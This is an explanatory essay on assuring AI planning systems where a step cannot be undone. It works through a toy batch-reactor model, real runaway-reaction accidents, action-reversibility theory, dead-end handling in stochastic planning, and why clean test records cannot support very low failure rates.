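# Assuring AI planning systems when a wrong plan cannot be undone

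## Planning systems, correct plans and irreversible steps

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes a description of the current situation, a goal, and a list of available actions, and works out which actions to take and in what order. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote an early one, STRIPS, at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971, and most planning languages still describe actions roughly the way STRIPS did. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) lists space missions, search and rescue, and logistics among the uses of such systems, and classes them as safety-critical because a failure could be catastrophic.

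Most bad plans do little harm. A delivery van that takes a wrong turn, for example, goes back and loses ten minutes. But some plans contain a step that no later step can repair. Nobody can test such a plan by trying it, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to trust it before that step happens.

### A plan for a batch reactor

Operators load a batch reactor with fixed amounts of raw material according to a recipe, let the whole reaction take place inside, and empty the tank before the next batch. A very simple reactor might have four actions, with three facts describing its state: whether the tank is full, whether its contents are cool, and whether the product is ready.

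| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| fill | tank not full | tank full |
| cool | tank full | contents cool |
| add-catalyst | tank full, contents cool | product ready |
| drain | tank full | tank no longer full, contents no longer cool |

A state is the complete list of facts that hold. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it, and its effects are the facts it changes. At the start, the tank is empty and the raw material will arrive hot, so none of the three facts holds. The goal is an empty tank with the product ready.

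The plan fill, cool, add-catalyst, drain is valid, meaning that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The tank starts empty, so fill can go first. The tank is then full, so cool can follow. Both preconditions of add-catalyst now hold, so it can run and form the product. Drain then empties the tank, and the goal holds.

If one action is left out, the plan becomes fill, add-catalyst, drain. At the second step the tank is full but still hot, so a precondition fails, and the only consequence in the model is that the plan is invalid. Carrying out the same plan in a real tank would add the catalyst to hot material. The reaction would then produce heat faster than the cooling system could remove it, and the vessel might burst.

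An irreversible action is one after which no available sequence of actions restores the earlier state (planning theorists define this formally in more than one way). By this definition, add-catalyst is irreversible even when it works as intended, because no action turns product back into raw material. That does no harm, since the goal is to make the product. But adding catalyst to a hot tank leads to a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Filling and cooling are reversible, since draining the tank undoes filling, and draining and refilling it undoes cooling.

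Shrinah and Eder write a planning problem as a triple (D, s₀, g). D is the planning model, the description of the actions; s₀ is the initial state; g is the goal. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ carries s₀ through a series of states to sₙ, and g must hold in sₙ. For the reactor, n is 4. Researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe its two files: a domain file for the kinds of object, their possible relationships and the actions, and a task file for the particular objects, initial state and goal. In the domain file, add-catalyst would look like this:

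```
(:action add-catalyst
  :precondition (and (full) (cool))
  :effect (product-ready))
```

If the engineer forgets "(cool)" in the second line, the three-step plan becomes valid. It is also shorter than the correct plan, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will always choose it.

An accident in Columbus, Ohio, on 10 September 1997 followed a sequence close to the three-step plan. Georgia-Pacific Resins was making a phenolic resin in an 8,000-gallon batch reactor. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) helped to investigate the accident and describes it in *How to Prevent Runaway Reactions* (1999). Contrary to the standard procedure, the operator added all the raw materials and the catalyst at once and then turned on steam to heat them. A high-temperature alarm sounded, and the operator shut off the steam. Shortly afterwards the reactor exploded, killing the operator, injuring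 four other workers and throwing the top of the vessel 400 feet.

Such reactions run away because the rate at which a reactor loses heat rises linearly with temperature, while the rate at which the reaction makes heat rises exponentially, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a digest of lessons from major chemical accidents. The bulletin includes "Procedure steps out of order" in its list of standard initiating events. The toy example is too pessimistic in one respect, though. EPA notes that staff who catch a runaway early can sometimes halt it by neutralising the catalyst or quenching the mixture with water. After that point, the step cannot be undone.

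### Irreversible steps in four fields

The Mars rover Spirit drove into soft soil and never got out, and in January 2010 NASA redesignated it a "stationary research platform", as Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit* reported. Radiotherapy patients in Panama received double the regular dose between August 2000 and February 2001 after an error in entering treatment-plan data, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). No later treatment can undo a dose of radiation. The US Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes a runaway reaction in Florida that killed four people in December 2007, ten minutes after the operator reported a cooling problem. A fuel tanker that a routing program sends into a tunnel may have no room to turn round, and if it catches fire inside,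 a new route will not help.

The two accidents in Ohio and Florida are evidence of how an irreversible step unfolds. Human operators ran the batches, so the accidents are not evidence about the quality of planning software.

### Where an error can enter

Shrinah and Eder list six parts of a typical planning system: the planning model, planning problem, planner, plan, executive and monitor. The planner only produces the plan. The executive carries it out step by step, and the monitor checks whether events match expectations. Errors can arise in any part, and a check on one part will usually miss faults in the others.

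The forgotten "(cool)" is an error in the planning model. In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) point out that a planner working from an inaccurate model produces plans that are correct according to the model but useless in practice. Sometimes the modeller could hardly have known better. Spirit's wheels broke through a crust into soft sand (*Dis-Spirit-ed*, Discover), and a model built from pictures of the surface would have shown firm ground. At T2, the CSB (2009) found through tests that the recipe allowed a second, unwanted reaction above 390°F, slightly above the normal production temperature. The owners were probably unaware that a runaway reaction could happen, so any model they wrote would have left it out.

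A planner with a correct model can still be given a wrong planning problem. If someone records the tank as already cool when it is still hot, an error-free planner will leave out the cooling step. A real case of bad input occurred at a hospital in Panama. The IAEA's *Radiological Emergency in Panama* (2001) reports that the hospital had a computerised system for calculating doses and that the emergency affected 28 patients.

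A planner may have bugs and return an invalid plan, or it may return no plan. *Robust AI Planning* (2025) notes that many planners rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search, and that these can leave a planner without an answer. It adds that the usual tools need so much memory and processing power that replanning is a problem for real-time systems built into machines. Returning no plan is harmless while the tank is empty, but hazardous once the catalyst is in and the temperature is rising.

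Several people may revise a plan before a machine executes it. Cesta and colleagues worked on MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter. MrSPOCK drafts a skeleton plan covering three months, which a science team and an operations team then refine down to a week and revise again every two days before anything runs. Each revision could remove a step that the planner had included. Plans also become outdated. Cesta and colleagues write that a valid plan can be brittle because disturbances that nobody could model in advance occur while it runs.

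The executive may carry out a correct plan wrongly. In Ohio, the standard procedure was safe, but the operator departed from it. At T2, the cooling system probably failed because of a blocked water pipe or a faulty valve. An executive that marks the "cool" step as done once it has sent the command, without checking the temperature, will move on to the catalyst step even if cooling has failed.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an unusually clear example of a runtime monitor. In its system, an AI coding agent builds a program that predicts how a game behaves. A plan executor simulates each plan in that program and plays the same moves in the real game. After every move except a final one, it compares the predicted screen with the observed screen and stops at the first difference. This design is good for a game but has two weaknesses for a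 reactor. First, the check comes after the move, when the catalyst would already be in. The alarm in Ohio had the same limitation, since it worked but sounded when the mixture was already hot. Second, the agent keeps direct access to the game, so it can bypass the executor. An irreversible step needs a stricter runtime monitor that checks the action beforehand and can block it.

### Kinds of planner

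Symbolic search planners start from the initial state and try out actions in the model, using heuristics to decide where to look first. Constraint solvers and optimisers translate the problem into formulas or equations and work on those. One such method builds a logical formula that has a solution only if a plan of a given length exists, then raises the length until a solver succeeds, which for the reactor happens at length four. A learned policy is a neural network that maps each state to an action, so its plan is a rule for choosing actions, not a list that someone could read beforehand. Language models write a plan as text. They used to do this badly, but Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best search planners they tried. Hybrids combine several methods, and those that join a neural network to a symbolic planner, solver or checker are called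 neuro-symbolic designs.

### From a sound planner to an assured system

A planner is sound if it never returns an invalid plan, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models guarantee neither. Corrêa and colleagues addressed soundness by running every plan through a validator, a program that checks a plan against its planning model, and discarding the plans that failed. A language model combined with a correct validator is sound but still incomplete, because the validator cannot supply a plan that the language model failed to find. Soundness also holds only relative to the planning model, so a sound planner given the reactor model without "(cool)" may send catalyst into a hot tank.

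Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the system serve the real need. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation to the product's purpose in its intended environment. An engineer can verify the requirement "The planner shall never place add-catalyst before cool", perhaps by proof. Validation must establish whether "cool" in the model stands for a temperature at which the real mixture stays under control, and whether the thermometer sits where the heat is. However, a plan validator performs verification in this sense, and Cesta and colleagues call the same checker, VAL, a plan validation tool in one place and a plan verification tool in another.

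Assurance covers both. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". For a planning system, the claim that matters is that the system is safe enough for its use, but the standard requires a more precise claim. It must state a property and the limits on its value, and it can also state how long it applies, under what conditions, and with how much uncertainty. For the reactor, the claim might be that over the next five years, with feed of the specified composition, the system will add catalyst to a hot tank in fewer than one batch in a million. Evidence is data such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. An argument connects the evidence to the claim, and an assurance case documents all three in a form an auditor can examine.

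The standard also uses logic's distinction between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true (a different use of "sound" from the one that applies to planners). The argument "The planner returns only valid plans, the model is accurate, therefore the plans will work" is valid, but it is unsound when "(cool)" is missing from the model, because the second premise is false. The more people rely on the system, the stronger the grounds for the argument must be, and they rely on it completely when a step cannot be undone.

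Different kinds of evidence support different premises of such an argument, so it makes sense to weigh each kind separately. Testing can show that errors exist but never that none remain, as Cesta and colleagues observe. Model checking, an automatic search through every state that the model can reach, can show that none remain, but the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the size of the model. The reactor's three facts allow eight combinations, while thirty would allow more than a billion. The search also covers only the model, so it would have found T2's second reaction only if someone had already included that reaction in the model. An operating record includes what the modeller left out, but only if it has already happened. T2 had made 174 batches, with several near-misses, before the one that exploded.

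## What planning theory says about actions that cannot be undone

The batch reactor has four actions, and a reader can see from the list that only add-catalyst cannot be undone. Many planning models are too large to check this way, so a program has to find the irreversible actions. To do that, it needs an exact definition of undoing.

### Reverse plans

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general definition of reversibility that later papers build on. The notation a[s] means the state that results when action a runs in state s. A reverse plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a[s] back to s. It must restore every fact in the model, including facts unrelated to the goal.

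Whether a reverse plan exists can depend on the state. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, therefore define several properties:

- An action is universally reversible if it has a reverse plan in every state where it can run.
- It is uniformly reversible over a set of states if one and the same reverse plan works in all of them.
- It is universally irreversible if it has no reverse plan in any state where it can run.

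Many actions fall somewhere in between, including fill in the reactor example. From the initial state, drain is a reverse plan for fill. But fill is not universally reversible, because "every state" includes "tank empty, contents cool", which makes no physical sense but is allowed by the model. If fill runs in that state, no sequence of actions leads back to it, since drain is the only action that empties the tank and it also makes "contents cool" false. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines a version of reversibility that covers only the states reachable from the initial state. This excludes "tank empty, contents cool", so under that definition fill is uniformly reversible by drain.

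The action Cool is universally reversible but not uniformly reversible. If the contents were hot, draining and refilling undoes the cooling. If they were already cool, the action changed nothing, so the reverse plan is empty. Both cases end in the same state, so no single sequence of actions can restore both starting states.

Add-catalyst has no reverse plan from a full, cool tank without product, but it is not universally irreversible, because it can also be applied when the product is already ready. In that case nothing changes in the model, so there is nothing to undo. Adding the precondition "product not ready" would remove this case.

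Chrpa and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes one version of the check much easier. If an action is both universally and uniformly reversible, its reverse plan can involve only the variables in the action's own precondition, so a checker can ignore the rest of the model. In their example, trucks carry packages along one-way roads. To find out whether driving from A to B can be undone, the checker can ignore the packages and consider only the truck's location. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, those two drives are the reverse plan. If no route leads back, the drive is universally irreversible. The theorem is also consistent with the result for fill, which fails the test because drain changes "contents cool", which is not in fill's precondition.

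A reversible action can never turn a solvable situation into a dead end, because the planner can undo it and follow whatever plan existed before. An irreversible action does not always create a dead end either. For example, add-catalyst is irreversible but leaves the goal one step away. Schwartz, Boockmann and Martin (2025) note in *On domain generators for the evaluation of action reversibility in STRIPS* that plans containing only reversible actions also withstand a change of goal halfway through. The reactor has no such plan, since the product cannot form without an irreversible step, so a rule against irreversible actions would keep the plant safe by stopping production.

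### Actions with several possible outcomes

The definitions so far cover only actions with exactly one result, but real actions can turn out in more than one way, and so can the actions taken to undo them. Med, Chrpa and colleagues extended the definitions to this case in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*. They replaced the reverse plan with a reverse policy, which gives the next action for each state that might arise. An action is weakly reversible if, after each of its outcomes, the policy might lead back to the state before the action, and strongly reversible if the policy is certain to lead back eventually.

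Their example is airing a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window afterwards may break it, and no action repairs a broken window. Airing the room is therefore weakly but not strongly reversible, because the window may survive. If the window can break only in a draught, the policy of closing the door and then the window always restores the room, so airing it from a state with both closed is strongly reversible.

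"Certain" here depends on an assumption called fairness, that every possible outcome of an action has some chance of occurring each time. Med and colleagues give the example of a worker unloading a package from a truck. An attempt can fail and leave the package inside, but the worker can try again, and under fairness one attempt will succeed. The assumption is reasonable for a package but wrong for a seized valve, because the hundredth attempt to open the valve will fail just like the first. If a faulty valve stopped the cooling at T2, a policy that relied on fairness would have kept sending the cooling command.

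### How hard the check is

Morak and colleagues proved that deciding whether a deterministic action is reversible in a given set of states is as hard as planning itself. To show that it is at least as hard, they add two actions to an arbitrary planning problem. "Start" turns a special blank state into the initial state, and "end" turns any goal state back into the blank state. "Start" can then be undone exactly when the original problem has a plan, so a program that could always decide reversibility quickly could also quickly determine whether a plan exists.

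*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) works out the complexity of reversibility for actions with several possible outcomes. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, July 2026) does the same for action schemas, which are templates such as "load package p onto truck t" that cover many particular actions.

| Question | Complexity |
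|---|---|
| Is a deterministic action reversible in a given set of states? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it universally and uniformly reversible by a reverse plan of polynomially bounded length? | NP-complete |
| Is an action with several outcomes weakly reversible? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible by one policy for all states? | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME |
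| Is an action schema reversible, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is an action schema reversible, for any objects and any logical condition on the states? | Undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Every known method for the hardest of these problems takes exponential time in the worst case, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably require it. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. These limits describe the worst case, and a particular factory's model may be easy.

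### What it costs to undo an action

A yes-or-no answer about whether an action is reversible leaves out how long and expensive the recovery may be. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan's AI research group, gives each action a positive cost and defines two reversal budgets. Each possible outcome has a lowest-cost successful way back, and the weak budget is the largest of these costs. The strong budget is the total cost of the worst possible run of a policy that guarantees the return. The models contain no probabilities, so an average cost cannot be computed.

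One example is a software agent that shops for a user. It can search for an item, add it to the cart, remove it, place the order, cancel the order before shipping, or return the item after shipping. Returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart can fail if the item sells out first, and the agent then has to search again.

Adding an item to the cart is easy to undo. If it worked, the agent removes the item, and if it failed, the agent searches again. Either action returns the agent to where it was at a cost of 1, so the strong budget is 1.

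Placing the order is different. The earlier state, which the agent must restore, is the one with the item in the cart:

- If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels, searches and adds, for 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
- If it has shipped, the agent returns the item, searches and adds, for 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.

The best-case cost is the larger figure, 12. But the last step can fail, and each failure adds a search and another attempt, which raises the total by 2. Under the fairness assumption the agent eventually succeeds, so the action is strongly reversible, but its worst-case cost has no upper bound.

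This result depends on how strictly one defines undoing. Returning the item costs 10 and happens only once. The total cost is unbounded only because the item must also go back in the cart, which a user who regrets the purchase does not want. If the target were "no order outstanding", the worst case would be 10. The formal definition requires restoring every fact, so anyone who uses reversal budgets in practice would have to decide which facts really need restoring.

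Canonaco and colleagues computed budgets for 1,871 actions from 20 standard test domains.

| Result with every action costing 1 | Actions |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed reversal with a finite worst-case cost | 383 |
| Guaranteed reversal under fairness, but no worst-case bound found | 506 |
| Possible reversal, no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

The 383 actions with a finite bound took a median of one action to undo and a maximum of two. Of the 506 without a bound, 504 came from one air-travel domain, so their share is weak evidence about planning problems in general. Med and colleagues had already classified those 504 as strongly reversible. Both results are correct, because a guarantee that an action can be undone does not limit how many actions undoing it takes.

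The checks were fast despite the discouraging complexity results. On a 2022 laptop, the search for a strong budget took about four seconds per action on average, and no run timed out. The search is fast partly because the program considers only actions that involve the variables in the original action's precondition, as in the truck example. A budget found this way is an upper limit, since a way back that needs a smaller budget may exist outside the restricted search. For the same reason, some of the 506 may have a finite bound that the program missed. The program gave no answer for 813 actions, or 43 per cent.

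Most test problems don't specify action costs, so Canonaco and colleagues assigned artificial ones using three formulas, such as assigning higher costs to actions that involve more variables. The classification stayed the same under all three, but the average weak budget rose from 4.5 to as much as 19.6. A budget in money or lost hours would need real figures from the plant.

They suggest using the budgets to decide when an AI agent should ask a person. An agent could carry out an action alone if the action's strong budget is small enough. It would need human approval if the action is irreversible, is only weakly reversible, or has no acceptable finite bound. In the shopping example, the agent fills the cart alone and asks before ordering.

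The rule is easy to state and errs on the side of caution, but Canonaco and colleagues did not test it with agents or people. It would let through at most 383 of the 1,871 actions in their test set and send the rest, about four in five, to a human. In the reactor, it would require approval for add-catalyst in every batch, even when the tank is cool enough. The rule detects irreversible steps but does not identify which of them are mistakes, so its value depends on how well the approver can recognize those mistakes.

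### Planning around dead ends

Reversibility is a property of single actions, but a planner must choose a whole policy, and it may also have probabilities for the outcomes. The standard model for this is the stochastic shortest path problem, in which actions have costs and outcome probabilities and the best policy reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard version assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, which rules out dead ends. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) removed that assumption in three stages.

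In the mildest case, dead ends exist but are avoidable, meaning that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from the initial state. A reactor whose cooling always works is an example, since a policy that cools first never reaches the dead end. Existing search algorithms need only small changes to handle this case. As the search continues, the cost estimate for a dead end grows without limit while the estimates for other states converge, so the policy ends up avoiding the dead end.

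Often no policy is certain to succeed. A planner can then assign failure a finite penalty, which Kolobov and colleagues call D. In their example, someone who needs to fly to a concert can hire a business jet or take a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice.

A fixed penalty D for dead ends can make a state look worse than a dead end even when the goal can still be reached from it. Suppose that D is 1,000 and that the state's only action costs 10.01, reaches the goal one time in a hundred, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 10.01 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,000.01, which is more than D. Raising D does not help if the cost of the action rises with it. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and incur D whenever the expected cost of continuing reaches D.

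Some planning researchers argue that failure on a climb of Mount Everest means the climber's death, which can be treated as an infinite cost. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so comparing costs can't identify the best one. They instead rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties.

The choice between a finite and an infinite price can decide which policy a planner returns. Suppose that a reactor has two policies. Policy A costs 10 per batch and fails once in 1,000 batches. Policy B cools more slowly and repeats its temperature checks, costs 100, and fails once in 10,000. With a price of D on failure, the expected costs are

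A: 10 + D/1,000

B: 100 + D/10,000

B costs 90 more per batch and avoids 9 failures in 10,000 batches. It is cheaper overall only if 0.0009 × D is greater than 90, so D must be above 100,000.

| Price of a failure | Expected cost of A | Expected cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.50 | 100.05 |
| 100,000 | 110 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 200 |

With an infinite penalty, B is the better choice whatever it costs. Kolobov and colleagues proved that every problem has a threshold above which a finite penalty leads to the same best policies as an infinite one. In this example, the threshold is 100,000.

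A penalty at or below the threshold gives no control over the failure rate. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a choice between an action that costs 1 and fails half the time and an action that costs 3 and never fails. If the penalty, D, is 4, both have an expected cost of 3, and a planner may return either one. They knew of no principled way to choose D, although they found it easy to guess in practice. In their experiments on 21 problems from planning competitions, a penalty of 500 always led to a policy that was also best under an infinite penalty, and planning with the finite penalty was at least ten times faster. But those problems were puzzles with made-up costs. In the reactor example, a penalty of 500 selects policy A, which fails ten times as often.

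An infinite penalty for failure has the opposite fault, because it justifies any expense that makes failure even slightly less likely. Suppose policy C costs a million per batch and fails once in 10,001 batches. It is chosen over B because its failure probability is lower, although it prevents only about one extra failure in 100 million batches. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) argues that policies chosen this way can be too conservative, and that the link between a finite penalty and the resulting failure rate is unclear. It proposes capping the probability of failure and finding the cheapest policy within that cap.

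With a cap of one failure in 1,000, that policy is A. With a cap of one in 5,000, A fails too often and B is safer than necessary, so the cheapest solution is to use A for one batch in nine, chosen at random, and B for the rest, at an average cost of 90. A safety engineer might find it hard to defend choosing at random which batches get the better checks. Still, a cap has a practical advantage over a price because it has the same form as an assurance claim such as "fewer than one batch in a million".

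### What the model leaves out

All these methods take the planning model as given, along with any probabilities in it. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this a little by counting how many disturbances of unknown probability it takes to break a policy. In its example, a drone can fly close to some trees or keep its distance. Both routes reach the target in still air, but one gust is enough to wreck the drone on the route near the trees. The count helps when nobody knows how often gusts occur, but someone must still have listed gusts as a possible disturbance and described where they push the drone.

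Theory can therefore identify irreversibility only if the model describes it. If the precondition of add-catalyst omits "(cool)", a checker will report no dead end after catalyst goes into a hot tank. Draining also counts as reversible in the reactor model because refilling makes the tank full again, although in a real plant the drained batch may be waste.

A model can also wrongly class a reversible step as irreversible. If it omits quenching with water, for example, some runaway reactions will look unstoppable when a quick operator could still stop them. This mistake costs money or makes planning needlessly cautious, but wrongly classing a step as reversible removes the reason to check it.

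## Why being right almost every time is not enough

An engineer who knows which steps are irreversible knows where an error would do the most harm, but not how much error is acceptable there. Two sorts of plan can be called "approximately correct", and only one is usually harmless.

Suppose the planner for the batch reactor returns fill, cool, drain, fill, cool, add-catalyst, drain. This plan wastes the first load and takes seven steps instead of four, but it is valid because every precondition holds and the tank ends up empty with the product ready. A plant manager may well accept it, especially if finding the best plan would take hours.

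Now suppose it returns fill, add-catalyst, drain. This plan is nearly valid. Three of its actions' four preconditions hold, but the fourth, which keeps catalyst out of hot material, does not. The plan is also only one action away from the correct plan, so a score that counted differences would rank it above the safe but wasteful plan, which is three actions away.

### Where tolerance is legitimate

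Some conditions do leave room for error. A plan may schedule cooling for minute 10, but no machine will start it at exactly that moment. Fox, Howey and Long (2005), in *Exploration of the Robustness of Plans*, extended the plan validator VAL to measure how much timing error a plan can tolerate. VAL shifts the time of every action by a small random amount, which they call juddering, and checks whether the altered plan is still valid. It repeats this 1,000 times by default and reports the share of altered plans that passed.

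In one example, a machine's temperature rises and falls, and nine actions must each happen close to a peak or a trough. The plan always works if no action moves by more than √10 (about 3.16) time units. When the actions could move by up to 4 units, only 122 of 1,000 altered plans were valid.

In another example, from a 2002 planning competition, the plan left a gap of 0.001 time units between a passenger finishing boarding and the plane taking off. When the timing of actions shifted by up to 0.001, the plan succeeded in about 43 per cent of runs. In 157 of 1,000 runs, the plane left before the first passenger had finished boarding. The obvious repair is to widen the gap.

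Fox and colleagues treat continuously changing quantities, such as the water level in a filling bath, in the same way, but they do not vary facts that change in discrete steps. The reactor has both continuous quantities and discrete facts. An engineer can allow for a thermometer that reads a degree too low by setting the limit for "cool" several degrees below the danger point, but no such margin makes up for leaving out the cooling step. The method also assumes that the model contains no chaotic or highly non-linear processes. A runaway reaction breaks that assumption because its heat output rises exponentially with temperature, so the margin has to keep the mixture well away from a runaway.

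Fox and colleagues also describe groups of simultaneous actions that work in every possible order except one. Ten actions have about 3.6 million orders, so if all are equally likely, the risk of failure is tiny. VAL's strict rules reject such a plan, although Fox and colleagues think the risk might be acceptable. It surely is if failure means a jammed conveyor belt, but if it means a burst vessel, the answer depends on how many times the plant will run the plan.

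### How small failure rates add up

The temperature example shows how quickly small risks accumulate. If the shifts are spread evenly over 4 units either way, a single action stays within its limit about 79 per cent of the time. The chance that all nine do is 0.79⁹, or about 12 per cent, which matches VAL's result.

The same multiplication applies to far more reliable steps. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, a 100-step plan works with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

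| Each step works | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The risk adds up over repeated runs in the same way. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the chance of at least one failure in n runs as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that each run fails. A planner with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 runs. The average number of failures is one, but some series of runs contain two or three, so about 37 per cent contain none. After about 23,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure reaches 90 per cent.

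These calculations hold only if failures are independent and the failure rate is constant, which is not always true of software. As Butler and Finelli note, a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and the randomness comes from its inputs. Suppose that one plant in 10,000 has a flawed planning model and fails on every batch, while the others never fail. The average failure rate per batch is still one in 10,000, but a plant picked at random has only a one in 10,000 chance of ever failing, however many batches it makes.

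### Why retrying does not rescue an irreversible step

A system can do much better than the table suggests if it detects its errors and tries again. Suppose a step fails once in 1,000 attempts, a sensor detects 99 per cent of the failures, and the system then undoes the step and repeats it. A failure goes uncorrected only when the sensor misses it, about once in 100,000 attempts. A plan of 100 such steps then works about 99.9 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent. This assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is not true if the step failed because a valve had seized.

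If one of the 100 steps is irreversible, the sensor detects its failures just as often, but the system cannot undo them, so the step still fails once in 1,000 times. The other 99 steps together fail about as often. The irreversible step therefore accounts for about half of the failed plans, and its failures do the lasting damage. A better sensor after the step would not prevent these failures. If a runtime monitor checks catalyst commands before they are carried out and blocks 99 per cent of the wrong ones, only one batch in 100,000 goes wrong at that step.

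Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a similar distinction for whole systems in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Designers can try to avoid faults, tolerate them, or recover after a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that recovery suits new technology that people must learn by using, but does not directly apply where the risks are existential, irreversible or otherwise grave for society. It can still contribute by detecting near-misses.

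### What a clean test record can show

At best, a series of tests produces no failures. By the rule of three, if n independent and representative trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the formula for repeated runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would make n clean trials even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for large n gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or almost exactly 3/n. Fox and colleagues use the same reasoning to require 59 clean runs to support a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, and 299 for at most 1 per cent.

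Even if T2's 174 batches before the explosion had all been independent and trouble-free, the rule would have allowed an explosion rate of up to 3/174, or one batch in 58. It would take three million clean batches to support the example claim for the reactor, that the system adds catalyst to a hot tank in fewer than one batch in a million. That would take about 820 years at ten batches a day.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, a single copy under test would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

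They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

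Littlewood and Strigini also worked out that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion of it should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. For a 95 per cent chance of five failure-free years, the observer would first need to see 95 such years. A developer's reputation adds only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, the same approach gives the eleventh a chance of 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

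Butler and Finelli note that a system needs far less testing time if it receives inputs rarely in use but runs quickly in tests, which helps planners. At a tenth of a second per test, their one-in-a-billion target takes 1.32 years of testing for a system that receives one input a day, and 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They call these figures optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must judge each answer. But a planner for a batch reactor runs once per batch, and a plan validator can judge its answers automatically. At a tenth of a second each, three million planning problems would take three and a half days. Testing can therefore support a claim that no more than one in a million plans is invalid in the planner's model, but not that plans fail as rarely in the real tank, because the tests don't include the thermometer, the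 valves or the chemistry.

Even the claim about valid plans depends on how testers chose the problems. Three million copies of one easy batch would count as a single trial. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must draw cases at random from the conditions of real use, which is harder than using the system haphazardly. The method of judging each result must also be correct, and future conditions must resemble those in the tests. A planner tested in winter, when the cooling water is cold, may first have to plan for warm water in July. The same requirements apply to evidence from a car's test miles or a rover planner's flight record.

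### The reply that proofs are fallible too

A defender of statistical testing can answer that all assurance is probabilistic, since even a proof leaves some doubt. A planner with a low enough measured failure rate would then seem to deserve as much trust as one with a proof.

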